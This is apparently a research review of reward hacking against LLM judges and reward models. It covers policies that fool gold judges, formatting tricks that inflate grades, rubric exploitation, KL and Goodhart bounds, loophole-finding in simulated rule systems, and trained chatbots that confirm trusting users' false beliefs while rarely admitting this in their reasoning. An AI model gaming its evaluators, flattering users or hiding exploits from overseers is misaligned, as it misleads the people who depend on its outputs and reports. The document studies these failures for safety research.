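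The runs with distilled reasoning judges do not count as overoptimization by the definition in the first section, because the gold judge's ratings never fell. But a user who wanted an essay would still call this overoptimization, because the gold judge had failed along with the proxy. The failure was apparent only from reading the outputs.

It is not clear why the policies in these runs learned to deceive the gold judge. The training judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. That would fit the results for judges trained without distillation, where the policies fooled the training judges but not the gold judge. It is also possible that careful reasoning blocked the easy exploits, so the policies eventually found one that works on careful judges in general. Their success against GPT-4.1 points towards this second explanation, but both could be true.

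Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once policies were capable enough to manipulate the evaluator. The Llama policy could have done this without planning to, since reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well. But the steep rise after 700 steps does not look like the smooth rise and fall in the 2022 curves, and someone who had stopped at step 600 would have seen a slowly improving policy.

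### A formatting habit on factual questions

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, accidentally found another sudden jump while training four models on four different mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model earned a reward for each answer that GPT-4o marked correct after comparing it with the reference answer. GPT-4o also occasionally graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that the model never saw in training. For 400 steps, GPT-4o marked about 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct, but within a few hundred more steps it marked about 95% correct.

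Su checked the final model on 150 of these questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only ten (6.7%) contained the reference answer, compared with twelve before training. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Five repeat gradings of the same answers gave almost identical results, so the false passes weren't due to chance in the grading.

The model had changed its layout, and now wrote longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and a section of supposed context. To test whether layout alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers in a similar way without changing their substance. The share that the judge marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, and by up to 17 points when a different model did the reformatting.

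The test has two weaknesses. First, a model that reformats a wrong answer may also correct it. Second, Su argues that the exploiting model had nothing left to gain from formatting, but that model's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points in the GPT-4o version of the test. Its HotpotQA score fell in both versions, which fits the argument better.

Even so, the judge's preference for headings, roughly ten points, had become a habit in the trained model. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers contained headings, against at most 22% in any other run. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes the same kind of amplification, in which a tendency in the judge becomes a rule in the trained model. In its experiments, a doubt that several judges shared turned into refusals by the trained model. Combining the judges into a jury did not remove the effect, because a jury can only cancel errors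 that its members don't share.

Su then replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of worked examples, with one of a few lines and set the judge's sampling temperature to zero. Many later runs showed no such behaviour. The new prompt may be the reason, but only one of the original 16 runs had found the exploit. If each run had a one-in-sixteen chance of finding it, there would be a 36% chance that another 16 runs under the old prompt would all look normal. Grading the old answers with the new prompt would be a more direct test.

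### Training on rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that splitting quality into separate yes-or-no criteria makes a rubric resistant to hacking without any additional training objective. Training runs from 2026 give little support to that claim, at least when the judge is cheap.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both used physician-written rubrics to grade the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Sonnet, which cost about 20 times as much per token, served as the gold judge. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, while Sonnet's averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score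 fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Neither decline was visible in the reward on the training rubrics, which averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run over the last 200 steps.

Sonnet also makes mistakes, but a constant error could not have made its score fall while the other judge's score rose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a training judge's error into random noise and a bias that varies with the response. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the average bias instead of the gold reward.

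Yang and colleagues tried to make the criteria harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of them at each training step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized" then earns no reward for the summary when that criterion is left out. In the science run, this simple change reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% left out and 16.4 with 50%, so most of the decline remained.

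Training against a better judge helped more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. At every checkpoint, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

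Here, agreement with the panel did identify the better judge. Before training, gpt-oss-120b matched the panel on about 92% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 76% to 83%. Agreement may be enough to tell a poor judge from a good one, even though it could not rank the closely matched judges in the study by Liu and colleagues.

The two judges made the same three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for about a third of the errors. They sometimes gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required claim, or was on topic without making the required point. As an example of the first kind, if a criterion for the tax chatbot asked for a filing deadline and the penalty for missing it, an answer with only the deadline might pass. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. In these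 runs, the exploits that multiplied were the ones present early on. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite with reasoning judges, where the decisive exploit took hold only late in the run.

Frontier models preferred even the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model only when they graded with the rubric. When they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The researchers suspect this happened because most criteria reward an answer for containing something, which favours long answers with many claims.

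The judges without a rubric are also language models, and they may simply dislike long answers. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, improved steadily under the stronger judge. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it could miss the same loss of quality.

If no criterion in a rubric mentions a quality, neither leaving out criteria at random nor judging the existing criteria more accurately can help with it. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training.

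## Does stronger optimization have to mean worse exploitation?

Many of the training runs in the previous section reached a good policy and then trained past it. If stronger optimization always does more harm, as these runs might suggest, then training should exploit a judge at least as badly as a prompt search does. Testing this requires a measure of optimization strength, and the usual candidate is KL divergence from the starting policy.

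### How far each method moves a policy

Best-of-n is the easiest case. Rank everything the base model might write in reply to a question by proxy reward, and give each output a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One sample is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs, where ln u averages −1/n. This gives the formula from the first section,

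KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one, the most the system can do is return that output every time, however many samples it draws. The KL divergence from the original model therefore cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The same limit applies to a pass-or-fail judge that passes half of all outputs, if the system breaks ties at random. With long texts and finely graded scores, two samples are rarely identical or tied, and the formula is nearly exact.

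Even these small distances can change the score a great deal. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples can beat a fresh sample on the same score up to n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

For prompts, where no such bound exists, *Compared to What?* (2026) measures the effect of an edit by the KL divergence between a model's answers before and after it, and notes that this quantity has no upper limit. Suppose the tax chatbot ends one explanation in a thousand with a worked example, and a new line in its prompt raises that share to 95%. This change alone puts the new policy at least

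0.95 ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.999) ≈ 6.4 nats

from the old one. Best-of-n could not move that far with fewer than about 1,600 samples per question, and a training run with a tight KL penalty might never do so.

If the company combines the methods by optimizing the prompt and then returning the best of 16 explanations, the limit of 1.84 nats applies only to the distance from the prompted chatbot. The distance from the original chatbot has no such limit, and adding the prompted chatbot's own distance from the original to the 1.84 nats does not give one, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

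KL divergence therefore doesn't show that prompt search is weaker optimization than training. Gao and colleagues similarly found it a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling.

### The worst exploit within reach

In the paper on optimizing the score, from September 2026, Wahi compares weight training, selection and prompt search without assuming that any of them is the strongest. Each method, with a given budget, has a class of policies it could produce, such as everything the chatbot would do under some prompt of up to 500 tokens. The proxy gap of a policy is its average proxy reward minus its average gold reward, with both on the same scale:

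g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

If one class of policies contains another, the worst gap in the larger class is at least as big as the worst gap in the smaller one, because the policy with the worst gap in the smaller class also belongs to the larger class.

This seems to answer the question, but only if training can reach every policy that a prompt can. A company that trains the chatbot with the optimized prompt still in place starts from the prompted policy, so that policy is within reach. A company that trains from the original prompt and caps the KL divergence at 5 nats cannot reach the policy with the worked examples, which is at least 6.4 nats away. Training only a small set of added weights might exclude other prompted policies.

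A second result limits how much the gap can change over a given distance. Let M be the range of the judge's error, from its worst underestimate to its worst overestimate. Then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(KL/2)

where π₀ is the starting policy. To see why, suppose the new policy moves a share T of its probability from some outputs to others. At worst, it moves all of it from the most underrated outputs to the most overrated ones, which changes the average error by M·T. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits T to √(KL/2).

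Suppose the tax judge overrates some explanations by up to two points and underrates others by up to one, so that M = 3. Choosing the best of four explanations can then widen the gap by at most 3 × √(0.64/2), or about 1.7 points. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 3 points, the whole range of the error, so it gives no information about policies farther than that. Most policies one would worry about in training are probably well beyond 2 nats.

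*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to the gold reward. If the gold reward runs from 0 to some maximum, selection cannot raise its average by more than that maximum times √(KL/2). A KL limit tight enough to rule out large exploits therefore also rules out large improvements.

Within the bound, a policy that moves farther can have a smaller gap. In an example from Wahi, the starting policy produces three outputs equally often, and all have a true value of 0. The judge scores the second output 1 and the others 0, so the starting gap is 1/3. One method can stay at the start or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280 nats. The other can stay or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a distance of 0.013 nats. The first method moves about twenty times as far, but away from the overrated output, so its worst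 gap stays at 1/3. The second moves slightly towards the overrated output, so its worst gap is 0.40.

Quality by the gold measure doesn't fall in this example, because every output is worthless from the start. Wahi uses a second example, with five outputs, to show a real loss of quality.

### A flaw close to the starting policy

The five outputs have the following probabilities and rewards. The last two columns give the scores of two different judges.

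| Output | Starting probability | Gold reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates d and e, which the starting policy rarely produces. Judge B is accurate about those two but overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. The starting policy has an average gold reward of 0.3085.

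Wahi computes the results of three methods against each judge. A flexible method, standing in for training, can reweight the five outputs freely, subject to a KL penalty that Wahi gradually relaxes. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 samples. A restricted method, standing in for a prompt, has a single dial with a maximum setting in each direction. Turning it one way favours e most, then d, then c, and turning it the other way favours a.

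Against judge A, the restricted method is the safest. With the flexible method, the gold reward rises to 0.666 and then falls to 0.398 as the penalty weakens. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 0.680 with 8 samples, but with thousands of samples the method almost always returns e and the gold reward approaches 0.100. The restricted method cannot concentrate on e that heavily, and its gold reward ends at 0.603.

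Against judge B, the restricted method turns its dial towards a, which raises the proxy reward to 0.870 and lowers the gold reward to about 0.042. The other two methods also lower the gold reward, and best-of-n brings it down to about 0.05 with only four samples. But at the weakest penalty in the example, the flexible method still has a gold reward of about 0.095, more than twice the restricted method's.

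Distance would have been a poor guide to exploitation here. Against judge A, the restricted method moves about 1.2 nats and nearly doubles the gold reward. Against judge B, it moves only about 0.4 nats, less than the limit for best-of-four sampling, but loses 86% of the gold reward. It didn't have to move far against judge B because half of the outputs already contained the flaw.

The result depends on the dial Wahi chose. If no setting had favoured a, the restricted method could not have exploited judge B in this way. Real prompts have many dials, and the numbers are invented, so the example can't show how often a prompt search would do this much damage. It does show that restricting the optimizer doesn't protect against an exploit that is already common. This might happen with a judge that overrates a habit the chatbot already has, such as hedging every statement.

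### When the gold reward falls

A judge can make large errors without causing any fall. The judge from the first section that rates everything one point too high has M = 0 in the distance bound, so its gap never changes. A fall depends on whether the outputs a judge ranks highest are better than the ones it ranks lower.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this question for best-of-n and similar methods. They rank outputs by proxy reward and examine how gold reward changes along the ranking. As n grows, selection concentrates on the top of the ranking. They distinguish four possible curves, according to whether gold reward rises or falls at each end of the ranking.

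| Gold reward at the bottom of the ranking | Gold reward at the top of the ranking | Predicted effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Decline from the start |

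The second curve is familiar from training against reward models, and the five-output example follows it against judge A. The third, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking, would mislead a company that tested only weak optimization. Suppose a judge ranks rambling explanations above short ones but puts the very best explanations at the top. Choosing the higher-ranked of two explanations could make the chatbot worse, while choosing the top-ranked of 100 could make it better.

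However, the two ends of the ranking do not always determine the curve. Against judge B, the better of two samples is already worse on average than a single sample, because the overrated output fills the whole upper half of the ranking and the gold reward collapses there. This happens even though the gold reward rises through the lower half, which should mean an initial improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the curve can turn at most once, whatever the gold reward looks like. That seems too strong. Suppose an output has a gold reward of 1 if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average gold reward for the best of n is then

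0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

It rises from 0.40 for one sample to 0.61 for three, falls to about 0.05 for 45, and rises again to 0.63 for 1,000. The theorem does hold if the gold reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. That may be common, but checking it requires gold scores for the top of the ranking.

The group's experiments show how much a small error among the top-scoring responses can matter. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed a gold reward that agreed with the proxy reward except among the responses the proxy scored highest, where the gold reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In one version, the two disagreed only on the top 5%. With 50 samples, the one with the highest proxy score comes from that 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 samples onward, a softer rule, which picks at random among the samples but favours high scores, produced a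 gold reward about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring sample. Tuning the softer rule required gold scores, which a company relying on a judge may have few of.

The same analysis applies to the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which scales each output's original probability in proportion to an exponential function of its proxy reward. Real training only approximates this. It updates weights that all outputs share, so reinforcing one padded tax explanation can also change how the chatbot answers other questions.

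### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters as well as their place in the ranking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error. That depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

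With a heavy tail, a policy can collect an enormous proxy reward while barely moving. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A policy that produces an error above 10,000 in one output per thousand gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward from those outputs. Under the starting policy, such errors have a probability of one in 100 million, so the KL cost is roughly

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) ≈ 0.012 nats

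If the errors are a hundred times larger and a hundred times rarer, gaining the same 10 points takes less than 0.0002 nats. If the chance of an error above x were instead e⁻ˣ, a light tail, gaining those points would take about 10 nats in both cases, and the penalty would discourage it.

When the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the proxy reward without limit while hardly moving from the base model. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average stays almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit, provided that quality itself has no ceiling.

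A similar result holds, under slightly stricter conditions, without relying on KL divergence. When the researchers kept only outputs above a score threshold and raised the threshold, heavy-tailed errors again left the gold reward at its original average. With heavy tails, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge error, while with light tails it usually needs some real quality as well.

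*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. An optimizer that ends at the base model's quality fits the weak form, since the work is no worse than it was at the start.

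The weakest assumption behind the reassuring results is that the judge's error is independent of true quality. A judge that overrates long explanations, for example, makes larger errors on explanations that padding has made worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and find that dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. They also construct a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which overoptimization occurs.

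Kwa and colleagues tested two actual reward models, which looked fairly light-tailed. For one of them, Starling 7B, the rewards on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, but the rewards for random token strings were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the Llama model and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

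An LLM judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 cannot have a heavy-tailed error, because it can never be wrong by more than nine points. The distance bound is similarly reassuring, because with a finite M the gap can hardly change while KL is close to zero. But a fixed scale prevents only this kind of failure. Optimizers exploited both Judge B, which scores between 0 and 1, and the training judges in the study by Liu and colleagues, which rated from 0 to 9. The tail results matter more when a developer trains a reward model on an LLM's preferences, as in canonical RLAIF, because a reward model's output usually has no fixed maximum.

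### Why training can turn against the gold reward

Unlike best-of-n, which draws from a fixed set of outputs, reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how these changes can first raise the true reward and then lower it.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point, and all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. The average reward is a linear function of the point, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and gold directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy direction from inside the shape raises both rewards. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side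 in a direction that still raises the proxy reward. Moving in this new direction may lower the gold reward.

A simplified version of the tax chatbot has two properties, clarity and length, which both start at 0. The judge's score is clarity plus length, and the advisers' score is clarity minus a fifth of the length. The directions in which the two scores rise fastest are about 56 degrees apart, so they mostly agree. The model can't raise clarity above 1 or length above 3. Training at first raises both equally, until clarity reaches its limit with a judge's score of 2 and an advisers' score of 0.8. After that, only length can grow, and by the time it reaches its limit, the judge's score has risen to 4 and the advisers' score has halved to 0.4.

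The judge's preferences did not change. The fall began because the model could no longer improve in the way that both the judge and the advisers valued. Karwowski and colleagues show that along such a path the proxy reward gained per unit of distance keeps shrinking, which makes later turns more likely to lower the gold reward.

A prompt search doesn't have to follow this path. The instruction "elaborate fully" could take the chatbot directly to a length of 3 with no gain in clarity. The judge would then give it 3 and the advisers would give it −0.6. The trained chatbot scores higher with both, even though it has gone past its own best point.

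The researchers tested their account on small artificial problems, such as moving through a grid, with pairs of rewards that differed by varying amounts. As optimization increased, the gold reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but most cases showed no such fall. Falls were less likely when the two rewards pointed in similar directions. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled their problems, so it doesn't estimate how often such falls would occur with LLM judges.

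The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, training should end once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below a threshold that depends on that angle. The rule prevented every fall in gold reward in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem and its size, because it stops training as soon as any gold reward within the permitted angle might decrease. For a chatbot, estimating the angle would require gold ratings, and distance would be far harder to calculate than on a grid.

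### The exploit available and the exploit found

Enlarging a class of policies cannot reduce the largest gap between proxy and true reward in the class, or lower the highest proxy reward. Neither fact determines the gap for the policy that the optimizer returns, because the optimizer selects for high proxy reward rather than a large gap.

Suppose the best prompt gets the tax chatbot 8.0 from the judge and 6.0 from the advisers, mostly by making it pad its answers. Training can reproduce that behaviour, but it can also teach the chatbot to apply a rule it used to get wrong, with scores of 8.5 from the judge and 8.3 from the advisers. A perfect optimizer of the judge's score would choose the second policy, and the gap would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.2. For training to do worse than the prompt search here, some exploit would have to score above 8.5 with the judge.

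Real optimizers are also imperfect. Wahi points out that a search through a larger class of policies may miss one that a more structured method finds quickly. A training run might sample too few of the legal terms that a judge scores highly to reinforce them, even though the model's weights could represent a policy that uses them.

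## Do prompt search and training find the same exploits?

Only experiments that give a prompt search and a training run the same reward can show whether they find the same exploit, and few exist. The largest is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), a different group from Liu, Yu and colleagues, who trained policies against reasoning judges. The paper introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems built to test whether a model that earns points under the rules will find loopholes in them.

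### Sixty attempts at each rule system

For 32 of the systems, the researchers took real rules on subjects such as drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes. A method gets credit for finding one of these loopholes when one of its plans exploits it. An LLM wrote another 20 systems around planted loopholes, and human annotators refined them. The LLM then retold the same 20 in invented settings such as a magical academy.

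The model under test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan in ordinary prose, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences and adds up the points. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the software adds a rule against it to the prompt, so later plans need a different approach.

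Each method gets 60 plans per rule system. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model writes ten batches of six plans under the growing list of rules, and its weights change after each batch. Iterative prompting also uses the growing list but keeps the weights fixed. Best-of-n draws all 60 plans at once under the original rules, and every plan counts, not just the highest-scoring one. The evolutionary method starts from a set of sampled plans and has an LLM combine and alter the successful ones.

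The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes, fictional settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical rules. If each system has ten loopholes, as the percentages suggest, it found 196 and best-of-n found 172. Its plans also matched a known loophole more often, 91% of the time compared with 79 to 84% for the other methods. It had no such lead on the planted loopholes, and in the fictional settings it finished more than seven points behind both best-of-n and evolutionary search. Liu, Mou and colleagues point out that each planted system is built around a single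 loophole, so there is little left to discover once a method has found it. That explains why further training doesn't help, but not why reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-n.

Part of the historical lead may not come from training. The first plan found by reinforcement learning covered 44.4% of the known loopholes on average, compared with 31.9% for the first plan from iterative prompting. That difference of 12.5 points is two thirds of the final gap between the methods. Yet both start with the same model and the same rules, so their first discoveries should be about equally good. Training could explain some of the difference if the first success often came several weight updates into the run. Otherwise, chance or some difference in the set-up favoured the training runs.

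The choice of model also mattered about as much as the choice of method. Four other open models trained the same way found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, fewer than best-of-n found with the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers give no best-of-n results for those four models, so the evidence that training finds more loopholes than best-of-n comes from one model.

Chance probably does not explain the whole 7.5-point lead. In a side experiment that changed the KL penalty, the share of loopholes found in a securities-trading rule varied between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern, so a single result can be off by a loophole or two. But errors of that size mostly cancel when averaged over 32 systems. The 0.4-point difference between reinforcement learning and evolutionary search on the planted loopholes is too small to be meaningful.

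The matched budget makes the comparison fair but the training very short. The training consists of ten updates on 60 plans, compared with 24,000 rollouts for the GRPO baseline in the GEPA experiments and the 1,200 steps after which policies were deceiving a gold judge. The experiment therefore measures which method makes the best use of 60 attempts, and a full training run might find many more exploits.

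SocioHack compares changing the weights with searching among outputs. None of its baselines is a prompt search in the usual sense. The evolutionary method takes its procedure from EvoPrompt, a prompt optimizer, but evolves the plans instead of the prompts. Iterative prompting changes the prompt only by adding the new rules.

We also can't tell from the averages whether the methods found the same loopholes. If reinforcement learning finds 61.25% of them and best-of-n finds 53.75%, the share found by both could be anything from 15% to 53.75%. To measure the overlap, we would need a list of the loopholes each method found in each system.

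In one of the study's environments, which is about social media, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as iterative prompting, whose best plan earned 720 points. The scoring scheme there awards points for every thousand views, so one plan that the simulator predicts will go viral can outscore everything else. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much better training is at finding flaws.

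### What happened after the loopholes were closed

A company that finds an exploit will usually try to block it and carry on. Liu, Mou and colleagues studied this by extending reinforcement learning from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the historical systems, again adding a rule after each discovery. The number of loopholes kept growing, reaching 65 in the airline system and 64 in the drug-patent system. But in three of the five systems, the highest score came within the first dozen or so iterations. It came at step 1 in the credit-card system and at step 0 in the airline system, where the model presumably wrote its best-scoring plan before any training. Plain sampling would probably have found both plans.

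Later plans often scored lower but used the same trick, reworded to fit the new rules better. The researchers saw this with the drug patents and the credit cards. Many of the added rules banned a visible feature of the exploit but not the underlying mechanism. The tax company could have a similar problem if it bans the phrase "elaborate fully" while the judge still prefers longer answers.

Exploits found by training were also harder to block than those from evolutionary search. When the researchers pooled all the plans and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds, the plans from reinforcement learning kept working markedly longer, although individual plans of both kinds took about the same number of new rules to block. The evolutionary plans were often far-fetched. An LLM judge rated their feasibility on the historical rules at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement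 learning. Iterative prompting also scored 2.8, so the implausibility comes from evolutionary search and not from keeping the model's weights fixed.

Multiplying the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. In three high-stakes systems, the average share was between 67% and 73% with a KL penalty and 70% without one. A model may not move far enough in ten updates for a KL penalty to matter. Making sampling less random was the strongest defence, but it lowered the share only to 57%.

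The trained model may have learned to exploit the simulator rather than the rules. The researchers checked this in two ways. First, human annotators judged 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions reasonable. Second, the researchers showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, and mostly picked whichever plan came first. The second check is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the model could have predicted the score.

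If the checks are right, the flaws in SocioHack are in the rules, so we can infer less about LLM judges from its results. The policy can read the rules it exploits, and any loophole in them can be written down as a plan. But a judge's bias toward a certain tone isn't described in any document the policy sees, so an optimizer has to discover it from the scores. Reinforcement learning can collect many thousands of scores, so it may have a bigger advantage over prompt search in finding such biases than the SocioHack results suggest.

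### Planted exploits under GEPA and reinforcement learning

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran both GEPA, a prompt search method, and reinforcement learning on three deliberately flawed rewards.

In the first setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. It earns the reward by following the hint when there is one and by answering correctly otherwise. In the second, simulated users bring a chatbot false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. Notes from earlier conversations show whether each user tends to trust AI advice or check it, and the reward favours agreeing with the users who trust it. In the third, the model builds chains of words, such as rock, roll, dice (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own links. An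 LLM grader reads the criticism along with the chain, so a model that admits to a weak link may lose points.

Prompt search and training both learned the exploit in all three settings, in some runs at similar rates. Only the exploit in the third setting depends on how an LLM grader reacts to what it reads, which is the kind of flaw a company would worry about in a judge. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had built one obvious exploit into each reward, so the results don't show whether the two methods would find the same exploit in a judge with a dozen subtle flaws.

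The researchers mainly compared how easily a person could discover the exploit afterwards. They checked whether GEPA's optimized prompt described it, and whether the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in its written reasoning. Most prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while trained models that exploited the reward about as often mentioned it less consistently. One prompt for the chatbot sorted users into "skeptics", whose ideas it should debunk, and "believers", whose ideas it should confirm. The trained models only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, and hardly ever mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

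The settings made exploits easier to spot in the prompts than in a trained model's reasoning, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. Even so, a company that wants to know what its reward encourages would much rather read one page of instructions than thousands of reasoning traces.

In the two settings where no prompt matched the reward from reinforcement learning, at least part of the gap arose because GEPA failed to find a better prompt. Biddulph and Carroll closed part of the gap by showing GEPA example outputs from a model already trained on the same task, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. So a prompt could express at least some of what the model had learned in training. The rest may be impossible to express in a prompt, or the examples may not have made it clear enough.

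GEPA unsurprisingly missed some exploits, because it searches by rewriting prompts. Agrawal and colleagues found that in most cases even a single rewrite can bring a large improvement. Such a rewrite can introduce a complete exploit in one step, but small adjustments that each add a little reward are much easier to make by updating a model's weights.

A prompt can cause an exploit without describing it. After GEPA finished, the researchers used an LLM to delete the objectionable instructions. This generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and made exploitation rarer, but in a few cases some exploitation remained. In the multiple-choice setting, where some hints took the form of a fake grading script, a leftover line calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" still made it copy answers from the script more often. In the chatbot setting, a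 leftover list of jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model confirm the user's suspicions. Someone checking an optimized prompt only for instructions to cheat could miss lines like these.

The prompt may also leave out an exploit that the model uses from the start. In an early version of the word-chain task, the unoptimized model often exploited the grader already, by skipping the self-criticism that the task asked for, so GEPA had no reason to add an instruction to skip it. The exploit appeared in the prompt only after the researchers reworded the task so that the model criticized itself properly.

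### Exploits that move between search and weights

If training mostly amplifies what a model already does occasionally, a search has a reasonable chance of finding the exploit first. One example is on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own answers, using a teacher model's assessment as the reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the researchers sampled answers from a student before training, ranked them by the teacher's average score and divided them into ten equal groups. In one setting, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they contained fewer, and a few pathological answers received some of the highest scores. Training then made such answers common. The researchers saw a similar failure with two larger teachers.

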